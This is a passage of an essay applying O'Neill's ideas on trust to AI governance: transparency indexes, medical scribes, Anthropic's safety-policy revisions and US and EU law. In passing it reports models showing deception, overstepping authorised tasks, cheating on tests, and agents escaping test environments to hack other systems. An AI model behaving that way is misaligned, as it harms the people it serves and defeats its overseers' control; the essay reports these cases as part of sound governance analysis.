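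Suppose a clinic asks patients to consent to the AI scribe by reading 3,000 words on a tablet in the waiting room. This would take more than twelve minutes at 240 words a minute, so most people will tap "agree" without reading it. The clinic then has a record of consent but no evidence that anyone understood. If the doctor explains the scribe in four sentences, and patients can refuse it without losing the appointment, their consent comes much closer to showing what O'Neill wants it to show.

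A simplified account can mislead, because whoever shortens it decides what to leave out. A doctor could truthfully say that the program saves time without mentioning that the recordings go to a company abroad. O'Neill asks for an account that is simple and honest but gives little guidance on what to include. A reasonable rule is to include anything that would lead a fair number of patients to refuse, and to let patients see the full version if they ask.

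### Three readers of one system card

In a 2012 report on open science, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, said that information should be accessible, intelligible, assessable (people can judge whether it is well supported) and usable. According to Aytac, O'Neill's book on digital communication treats the first three as conditions that every act of communication has to meet.

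Whether a document passes depends on who reads it. Suppose the developer of M 4.1 publishes a 150-page system card in 2026. It contains refusal rates, exam scores, a description of the safeguards and a few pages on privacy, but nothing about scribes.

| Test | Specialist in AI evaluation | Medical director | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible | Yes, except for the private test questions | Yes | Only if the patient knows which model the scribe uses |
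| Intelligible | Yes | The summary, and parts of the rest | Hardly any of it |
| Assessable | Partly, by checking the statistics and rerunning the public tests | Only with an expert's help | No |
| Usable | Yes, for deciding what to test next | Barely, because it doesn't cover clinical notes | No |

Even the specialist's column may overstate what specialists can check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 developers disclosed about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products. Only two had released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to rerun tests of what the model can do. None had adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions.

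IBM, which disclosed more than any other company, reported a score of 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information, and explained that high scores are good. A specialist who knows the test can compare these scores with another model's, but a patient can't tell whether 0.81 means that the model leaks personal details 19% of the time or something else.

One document is unlikely to suit all three readers. The specialist mainly needs the details behind the claim that M 4.1 refused 990 of 1,000 requests for help making chemical weapons, and access to the raw material:

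> We sent each request to M 4.1 once, and an AI model marked the replies. Two chemists re-marked 200 of them and disagreed with its marks on 3. Approved researchers can inspect the requests, replies and marking instructions at our office. We have not checked whether similar requests appeared in the training data.

The specialist can re-mark the replies, look for requests that are nearly identical and notice the admission about training data. The medical director needs none of this. The software firm that sells the scribe is in a better position than the developer to write the director's version:

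> The scribe runs on M 4.1. In November, doctors compared 2,000 of its draft notes with recordings from outpatient clinics at two hospitals. The scribe got a dose wrong in 4 of them. At 400 notes a day, we expect between one wrong dose every three days and two a day before your doctors check the drafts. We have not tested it in emergency departments or with interpreters. We will give you 30 days' notice before changing the model. Both hospitals will take your call, and you can try the scribe on 200 of your own recordings before you sign.

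The range is wide because 4 errors in 2,000 notes are compatible with a true rate from about 0.08% to 0.51%. The director can check much of this statement by phoning the hospitals. The trial on 200 recordings is well worth an afternoon because it would almost certainly expose a scribe that makes a dose error in 1 note in 20. It would not confirm the error rate, since a scribe that makes a dose error in 1 note in 500 has a 67% chance of making none in 200 notes.

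A patient is even further from the evidence. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* makes a similar point about governments. Lay users can't understand how AI works, and the public finds it still harder to learn what a government is doing with AI when it has bought the tool from a private vendor. The doctor could tell the patient:

> A computer program will listen to us and draft my notes. It sometimes mishears doses, so I read every draft before I sign it. We delete the recording after 30 days. If you'd rather not use it, I'll type the notes myself. Before you go, I'll read your medicines and doses back to you.

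When the doctor reads out "fifty milligrams", a patient who remembers hearing "fifteen" can object. Patients can help check the dose, which matters most to their safety, without knowing anything about AI. They have to trust the hospital to delete the recordings, because they can't check that themselves.

### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual attempt to measure how much AI developers disclose. For the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four of these concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company handles the effects.

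The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to report on themselves. They compiled reports on six others from public documents, using an AI agent to help them search. Two people independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Company | Score out of 100 |
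|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Midjourney | 14 |

The average for all 13 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, was 41. Companies earned an average of 69% of the points for their acceptable use policies, but only 32% for risks and 15% for the properties of their training data. According to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, these differences mainly reflect how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

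The average was 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues added new companies, made some criteria stricter and kept only nine indicators exactly the same. Individual answers are clearer evidence of a decline. OpenAI named its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much training data it used. The 2025 scores are also getting old, since they cover the companies' flagship models as of May that year.

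A company can earn a point for publishing the results of its risk tests even if the results are terrible, and often for explaining that a contract forbids it to disclose something. This is a sensible way to record candour, but a buyer shouldn't take a high score to mean that a model is safe. Almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of examples that the researchers had supplied. That makes them easier to compare, but it also shows that a company can learn to answer the way the markers like.

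The Index also reveals little about whether a non-expert could use what a company discloses. The 2023 and 2024 editions covered whether laypeople could follow a company's account of its risks, but none of the 2025 indicators does. Some indicators do cover whether specialists could rerun a test. In the Royal Society's terms, the Index mostly measures whether information is accessible, and sometimes whether an expert can assess it.

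The website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what goes into their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. Four companies are too few to prove this, and one of them, Amazon, had only a middling score. Still, the medical director's hospital may be able to get answers by asking for them before it signs a contract.

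### Stated uncertainty, labels and certificates

A software firm might fear that the range in the director's version would put buyers off. Spiegelhalter says a source can be open about uncertainty without losing its audience's trust. He draws on research in Cambridge, including experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020. They showed people figures with and without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust only a little, while a vague verbal warning tended to reduce it more. The figures were about subjects like unemployment, so the result may not carry over to AI.

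Trust is also an incomplete measure of success here, because a statement of uncertainty should sometimes reduce it. A good way of stating uncertainty would make readers more cautious about a small test without making them distrust a large one. Average trust alone would not show whether readers had distinguished between the two.

Labels and certificates raise the same difficulty. Suppose researchers show each buyer either a good scribe or a bad one. Some buyers see no label, some see a reassuring label that appears on both scribes, and some see a label given only to scribes that pass a test of doses. The invented results below show why the researchers need to include the bad scribe.

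| Condition | Would buy the good scribe | Would buy the bad scribe | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 50% | 40% | 45% | 10 points |
| Reassuring label on both | 70% | 60% | 65% | 10 points |
| Label only for scribes that pass | 75% | 20% | 47.5% | 55 points |

The gap shows that the reassuring label didn't help anyone tell the scribes apart. That label also increased sales of the bad scribe. If the researchers looked only at the average, the reassuring label would seem a great success and the useful one almost pointless.

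How useful the label is depends on the test behind it. If half of all bad scribes passed the test, and buyers treated them like good ones, buyers would choose bad scribes 47.5% of the time and the gap would shrink to 27.5 points. They couldn't tell, because the label would look the same. Buyers who rely on a certificate therefore have to trust whoever issued it, and the certificate needs the same parts as any other checkable claim.

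### Nguyen on experts who have to explain themselves

In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen agrees with O'Neill that transparency can undermine trust, but thinks she underestimates the harm. O'Neill worried that experts would act on their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen argues that experts may stop acting on their real reasons altogether.

Outsiders often can't follow experts' reasons, because some are too technical and others come from experience that is hard to put into words. A skilled paediatrician, for instance, can tell at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention. The argument is that if experts have to justify every action to the public, they will feel pressure to do only what they can explain. They then lose some of the skill that made them worth consulting.

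Nguyen illustrates this with the US National Endowment for the Arts, which funds theatre. Members of Congress suspected it of favouritism and accused it of mishandling money because its plays had done badly at the box office. Under this kind of pressure, experts can respond in several ways:

- **Deception:** They fund the best plays and invent a popular justification. This is hard when anyone can look up ticket sales.
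- **Limitation:** They consider only plays that will sell reasonably well, and choose the best of those.
- **Guidance:** They choose plays because they will sell.

Guidance does the most damage because the experts have adopted the outsiders' standard as their own. Nguyen cites research on American law schools, where administrators at first weighed magazine rankings against their other values. Within a decade, most seemed to treat the rankings as their main goal. This can happen without formal penalties, which is partly why Nguyen calls transparency a form of surveillance.

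Communities can also have reasons that outsiders don't fully appreciate. At one university, a support programme for LGBTQ+ students wanted spaces that only those students could enter. Administrators understood the request, but Nguyen thinks they did not appreciate the reasons for it as fully as people who had lived with harassment did. Having to persuade administrators partly defeated the purpose of staffing the programme with people who had that experience.

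Something similar could happen to the doctors who test a scribe. One of them might read a note that gets every word right but makes a frightened patient sound difficult. If the hospital publishes only the number of wrong doses, this doctor has no obvious place to report the problem and may eventually stop looking for it.

Nguyen's argument is strongest against simple public scores, which feature in many of the examples. For years, one charity watchdog ranked charities by how little they spent on administration, which pushed them to employ too few staff. Nguyen deliberately chose such cases as the most intrusive kind of transparency. They are weaker evidence against publishing a doctor's comments on ten misleading notes, with the patients' details removed. Nguyen is also a little unfair to O'Neill, who argued in the same lectures that performance indicators change what professionals do.

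AI developers fit Nguyen's own exception fairly well. Nguyen thinks transparency is easier to justify for COMPAS, software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime and informs sentencing, because mistakes do so much harm and the developers' expertise is incomplete. Its developers know how to build a rule of fairness into an algorithm, but this does not make them experts on what is fair. Engineers who understand a general-purpose model likewise have no special knowledge of how much risk a patient should accept. Engineers' hunches may still deserve respect, and a company shouldn't ignore an experienced tester who thinks a model is unsafe but can't yet prove it. An executive's hunch that the model is ready deserves less deference, because the company profits if people accept it.

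### The case for disclosure

Disclosure can protect people who never read it. Suppose a developer publishes a false test result in enough detail for experts to check, and 20 experts each have an independent 10% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A developer that expects those odds has a good reason not to lie. A patient benefits from this without understanding the test, just as people who never read company accounts benefit when journalists read them.

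This sort of checking already happens. Reed and colleagues could show how Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with human experts in biology because Google DeepMind had published the model's scores. Rivals have a strong motive to find mistakes, and a newspaper can explain a finding in plain language. The Transparency Index has also made new information public, including some companies' measures to prevent theft of their models.

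But outsiders can check only what a company gives them. If it leaves out the test questions, the 20 experts may be unable to notice the false result. Companies also prefer to publish good news. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies disclosed tests of what their models could do, but only four tested the risks before release and published the results at the time. They suggest that strong capability scores help sell a model, while admitting risks could invite lawsuits.

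Even complete disclosure might not be enough for AI. *Seeing without knowing*, an article in New Media & Society, criticises the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. If a developer published all of a model's billions of internal numbers, no doctor could tell from them whether the model would confuse "fifteen" with "fifty". The doctor would learn much more by playing it some recordings and checking its output.

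O'Neill's argument therefore shows that published material needs readers who can use it, and it gives developers no excuse for publishing less. For a system card, those readers will usually be specialists, so the developer has to inform everyone else in some other way.

### When to rely on an intermediary

An intermediary, such as a regulator, a medical college or a consumer organisation, can read the evidence on other people's behalf. Many hospitals could share one competent reviewer, who would read the system card and send them all a two-page summary, just as they could share the cost of one audit. Aytac describes O'Neill's related concern that online media have weakened the editors and other gatekeepers who used to enforce standards of accuracy, however imperfectly.

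The public then has to decide whether to trust the reviewer, as it does with auditors. Nguyen points out that making the reviewer justify every judgement to the public would bring back the pressure to use only simple reasons.

Nguyen finds some hope in the philosopher Philip Kitcher's idea of tracing trust through neighbouring fields. I can't judge a theoretical physicist, but I can see that bridges stay up, so I have reason to trust the engineers who build them. The engineers can judge materials scientists, who can judge applied physicists, and so on up to the theoretical physicist. Similarly, the medical director might trust the hospital's pharmacist about doses, and the pharmacist might know a clinical computing specialist who can judge AI testers. Shorter chains are better because each step adds some risk. If people at each of four steps choose well 90% of the time, the chain is sound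 only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The last link in the hospital's chain is also weak because AI testing is such a young field.

Some questions don't need a chain, because outsiders can judge the result themselves. Nguyen uses "litmus test" for a result that outsiders can recognise and that reliably identifies real expertise, such as a bridge that doesn't fall down. The read-back of doses is a similar test for a single note. An intermediary is more useful when few people can judge the evidence, when publishing it would be dangerous, or when many people need an answer to the same question. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon meet all three conditions. But an intermediary can't decide for patients whether they mind being recorded, because patients know their own values best.

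Hospitals that rely on one intermediary also share its mistakes. If it overlooks a fault in a popular scribe, they may all buy that scribe. Hospitals can reduce this risk by reporting the errors they find and by asking the intermediary to publish its record. For example, the record might show that the intermediary approved 40 scribes and that hospitals later withdrew two of them for recording wrong doses. The medical director can understand this without understanding any of the tests, but the record is reliable only if the hospitals were checking the scribes' notes.

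## Deciding how much AI companies may govern themselves

So far, AI companies have mostly decided for themselves what they must do. O'Neill's intelligent accountability leaves institutions some room to govern themselves, so a developer could reasonably ask for the same. Whether it should get that room depends partly on how closely it resembles the institutions she had in mind.

### How AI companies differ from schools and hospitals

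O'Neill was writing about public professions that had too many inspectors. If the government had scrapped half the targets in the English star ratings, hospitals would still have been judged on the other half and had to answer to the courts and the medical regulator. AI developers, by contrast, face so few outside checks that halving them would leave hardly any. Developers choose most of their own tests, and METR could examine OpenAI's agents in August only because OpenAI let it in.

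Schools and hospitals also have fairly settled aims. People argue about how to teach reading, but they agree that children should learn to read. With AI, people haven't agreed on how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for faster medical research. *Capital Failure* (Cohen, 2015), a review of a book on the financial crisis, describes a chapter in which O'Neill wants managers judged against the basic obligations of their roles. Surgeons have had a long time to work out those obligations, but AI developers have no common professional code. An engineer who hides a bad test result can go to work for a rival, whereas a doctor who covers up a fatal mistake can lose the right to practise.

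Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Investors are therefore paying for the work that most worries safety researchers.

Banks are probably a closer comparison to AI companies than schools are. London banks lied for years about LIBOR, an interest rate used to price loans around the world, although regulators had assumed that the banks' concern for their reputations would keep them honest. Cohen argues that investment banks fail O'Neill's own test because their track record shows they can't be trusted. Cohen wants regulation that is "intrusive and overbearing", a phrase from the journalist James Surowiecki.

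Natalie Gold argues in the same book that people threatened with punishment learn that the relationship isn't based on trust, so they look after themselves. Cohen asks why bankers who won't obey rules would respond to an appeal to their better nature. O'Neill can accept much of this, because she recommends refusing to trust a bank with a terrible record.

### Borrowing O'Neill's argument to resist regulation

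A lobbyist could use O'Neill's work to make a fairly persuasive case that governments should leave AI developers alone. Targets distort whatever they measure, record-keeping takes time, and O'Neill and Bardrick warn in their briefing that too much regulation fosters cultures of mere compliance. Some of these premises are true. If a law made every developer run the same 50 tests, developers would soon be training models to pass them.

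But the speech leaves out most of the proposal. O'Neill allows self-governance only within a reporting framework in which independent people judge the results. The chapter that Cohen reviews lists legal, financial and democratic accountability among the forms that may suit managers, depending on the context. In the briefing, O'Neill says that a good culture demands compliance and other standards too, so the law is a minimum. Reisz observed that her argument can sound like an insider's plea to trust professionals, and O'Neill answered that she had moved on from trust to trustworthiness. A developer that wants to use her argument has to show evidence of its own trustworthiness.

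A lobbyist for self-governance can still quote O'Neill's remark that a shared culture can be "faster, cheaper and more pleasant" than relying on law, regulation and accountability. This is true of an institution with a good culture, but a regulator can't assume that a company has one.

### Safety frameworks as commitments

Safety frameworks consist mostly of promises, so it matters who can release the company from them. If a driver promises to pay for the dent in your car, only you can release him from that promise. But a company that writes its own framework can release itself by publishing a new version.

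Anthropic was the first developer to publish such a framework, and its log of revisions makes the changes fairly easy to follow. The main ones appear in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allowed six months between full evaluations instead of three, and replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far from the danger thresholds |
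| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added thresholds, but dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer required security against sophisticated insiders at the level then coming into force |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separated the company's own plans from recommendations for the industry, and added regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let a trust that oversees the company demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
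| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated AI research, and guaranteed fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 staff instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Some of these changes weakened the policy and others strengthened it. In October 2024 Anthropic also listed several ways in which it had fallen short during the first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, so the model may have looked less capable than it was. O'Neill wants institutions to report their failures, and this is a decent example. But Anthropic responded to the late evaluations by doubling the permitted interval between evaluations. It argued that rushing makes tests worse, which may be right, but a hospital that doubled its four-hour target after missing it would be expected to justify the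 change.

The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) said that new measures in this version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

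Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. GovAI, an AI governance research group, is less critical in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It considers honesty about constraints better than retaining promises that the company won't follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse.

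GovAI is right that an empty promise is worse than none. But Anthropic could have stated the condition in 2023, before people relied on the promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He was making a point about how good behaviour spreads, but it also means that people chose employers partly because of such practices. A notice period would protect them. At present a new version can take effect the day Anthropic publishes it. If a weaker version had to wait 90 days, people who relied on the old one could object or make other plans.

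Anthropic's reason for the change is also an argument against letting companies govern themselves. Suppose two developers would each accept a cost of $3 billion to make their models safe. A pause costs each of them $1 billion if both pause, but $5 billion to one that pauses alone. Both would welcome a joint pause, but neither would go first, so their good intentions would achieve nothing without a rule binding both. Anthropic draws much the same conclusion in its policy, which says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

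Version 3.4 still contains two promises to delay. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has better safeguards. In the most likely situation, where several developers are close together and some are careless, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

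### What happened when Anthropic met its own threshold

One threshold in the policy concerns AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if the pace of progress doubles, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the pace, two years of progress happen in one, so the gain becomes 9² = 81 times.

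Measuring this is difficult. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR calculated from the private version that the figures implied 1.97. In the example, that would be a yearly gain of about 76 instead of 81. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

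On 10 November Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Acting on a forecast is sensible, because by the time a faster trend shows up in the data, the research behind it is already finished. But Anthropic made the statement in an amendment to its share sale prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had also redacted some of its forecasts from what METR could publish, so outsiders didn't have enough evidence to assess its conclusion.

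Under the policy, crossing this threshold calls for fuller logging of AI development, ambitious security research and outside review, but it does not automatically require the company to slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as in the previous year, although Amodei was calling for a slower pace.

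On 30 November Anthropic did more than the threshold called for. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause should count in Anthropic's favour. Outsiders can easily see whether it releases a model, but not what it does with the models it keeps for its own staff, which matter most if the worry is AI speeding up AI research.

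Anthropic has also met some smaller goals early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal of building, by January 2027, a system that finds ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders the company rewards for doing so. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing the system with the outsiders on its biological weapons safeguards. Because Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, the goal's completion is better evidence of effort than of success.

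### Who could object

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a risk is acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the right to elect most of the board. The board and the trust have to approve the risk report only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger partly unavoidable. The two officers also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

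Other people can object in various ways:

- Staff can report a breach anonymously. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public.
- Outside reviewers can publish criticism as long as they keep confidential details out of it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.
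- The trust can demand an outside review. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.
- Shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms if they hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the case, as Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains.

Anthropic's arrangements are real checks, but they are much stronger on answerability than on enforcement. METR's blunt verdict shows that at least one of them works. However, a reviewer can only criticise a release, and customers and the public have no formal part in the process.

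Sharma would test such arrangements by asking who has authority to pause, whether the company could afford it, and what happens to a manager who ignores the rules. The company could probably afford 90 days without a new model, since Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in cash and a positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. A long pause would be harder because it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times its cash. Sharma wants anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive can't go ahead and explain later.

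### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI abandoned its planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, and that model cheated least in Gray Swan's tests.

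A company that gives up a launch accepts a loss, and O'Neill treats this kind of vulnerability as good evidence of trustworthiness. The strength of that evidence depends on what a less scrupulous company would have done. Suppose you think a company is equally likely to take its safety standards seriously or to care only about sales. If a serious company would shelve a deceptive model 60% of the time and a sales-minded one 20%, learning that the company shelved it should raise your confidence that it is serious from 50% to 75%. But a sales-minded company might also shelve the model because customers don't want an agent that deceives them. If it would do so half the time, your confidence should rise only to about 55%.

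OpenAI would give more convincing evidence that it can govern itself if it held back a model for failing a test customers would never have noticed, even though they would have loved the model. Outsiders would also need to know how many models had failed the same tests and been released anyway. One reported success wouldn't show this, but OpenAI could by publishing the standard in advance and letting an auditor count the exceptions.

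### Reading the 2026 resignations

O'Neill distinguishes three kinds of institutional culture in her part of the briefing with Bardrick. A corrupt culture undermines or evades honesty, competence and reliability. A culture of mere compliance supports obeying the law but nothing more. In a good culture, people also care about wider standards, check whether colleagues are meeting them and challenge those who aren't.

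Several people challenged AI companies in the autumn of 2026, some by resigning. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) quotes him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

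Robinson's departure should probably worry readers of system cards most, because Robinson knew how OpenAI put its safety reports together. The departure is evidence that at least one well-placed person didn't think challenging the company from inside was working. Hubinger's remarks are more encouraging about Anthropic, since a senior employee could say something alarming in public and stay. Neither case is enough to classify the culture of a company of thousands of people, which can be good in the safety team and worse in sales.

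Counting resignations doesn't help much either. Imagine three companies where 200 employees think a planned release is reckless. In the first, managers listen and delay it, so nobody leaves. In the second, managers ignore them and two people resign, while the rest stay until their shares vest. In the third, staff have learned to keep quiet, and again nobody leaves. The first company is the best of the three and the third is the worst, but outsiders see no resignations at either.

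Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The report is more informative than a resignation because it includes people who stayed, but it doesn't give a proportion, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones.

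In its reply, OpenAI could point to GPT-6.1 Astra, but readers would learn more if it reported how many times staff had objected to a release in the past year and how often the objection changed the decision. Anthropic already gives its board quarterly updates on reports that it has broken its policy, and it could publish the number of those reports. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. In O'Neill's terms, such a review can detect a failure of compliance but gives little evidence of whether the company's culture goes beyond compliance.

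In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. If they all left, the companies would lose the people most likely to challenge a bad decision. The advice makes more sense if managers have stopped listening to these staff, but outsiders can't easily check whether they have.

### What the law requires

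On this evidence, AI companies have earned some freedom over their methods. They know more than legislators about how to test a new kind of model, and a test written into a statute would soon be obsolete. But they haven't earned the freedom to choose who assesses them, decide what those assessors may publish, or drop a safeguard when it becomes expensive. Existing laws give them more freedom than that, especially in America.

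| Law | Who writes the standard | Who judges | What the public can read | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mostly the developer, in its own framework | The attorney general, who can sue | The framework, changes to it and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mostly the developer | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | Much the same, plus an annual report from the office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
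| The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice | Legislators, with details from independent experts | The European Commission's AI Office | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train very large models. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can enforce promises that used to be voluntary. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish staff who warn of serious dangers. They can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore have required Anthropic to explain its February rewrite but would not have prevented it. But Anthropic addresses SB 53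 in a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so readers have to work out which promises the state can enforce.

California therefore gives developers generous room to govern themselves, as O'Neill wanted, and gets an account from them. It lacks an informed, independent judge, because the attorney general can sue over a false statement but has no standing team to examine models. The $1 million sanction is also weak, since a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes.

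After amendments, New York's law closely follows California's. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Its fines are hardly more of a deterrent than California's. The new office it creates could become the informed judge that California lacks, if New York can hire people who understand the models.

The EU comes closest to O'Neill's conditions on judgement and consequences. Independent experts drafted its voluntary Code of Practice, and developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law. Meta refused to sign when the Code appeared in 2025. Under the Code, developers of the most powerful models write their own frameworks but send them to the AI Office, and they must normally use outside evaluators. Since August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself,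 restrict their sale and impose fines. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion for the company with $50 billion in revenue, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

The EU does less well at informing the public. Full reports go to officials, who can understand them, while a hospital may see only a summary. The law may also fail to cover experiments on models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). If they are right, the regulator can assess a model after release but not the experiments in which the hacking occurred.

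### The bills before Congress

Members of the US Congress have put forward three stronger proposals, none of which is law, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A public body would do the judging, and a company that failed could be stopped from releasing its model, which would hurt it far more than a $1 million fine. The bills rely more on the regulator's actions than on public reporting, so they would do more to meet O'Neill's demand for consequences than her demand for intelligible reports.

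The three proposals differ on who sets the safety standard. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal standards, which leaves companies the most freedom to set their own. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so in practice the regulator would decide what is safe enough. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies. This would avoid the weakness of METR's position, which is that it depends on an invitation. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

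Amodei's outline for legislation overlaps with these bills. It includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of AI-driven improvement. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily. O'Neill should welcome a company's request for binding rules, because the company is offering to give up the power to release itself from its promises. But the company may also help write rules that suit it, so legislators need advice from people who don't work for developers.

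A licensing regulator could repeat the mistakes of the star ratings if it approved models on a few fixed scores. The evaluators in the draft SAFE AI Act fit O'Neill's proposal better, provided they can examine whatever they think matters and publish what they find. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. If AI progress continues at twice its earlier pace, those 18 months would bring about as much progress as three years did before.

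## What organisations that deploy AI owe the people affected

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties on developers, but a patient who finds the wrong dose in notes written by an AI scribe will complain to the hospital. The hospital chose the scribe, decided which clinics would use it and asked doctors to rely on it. The hospital can't answer the patient by pointing to the developer's tests, even if they were honest and thorough, because the developer tested the scribe on other people.

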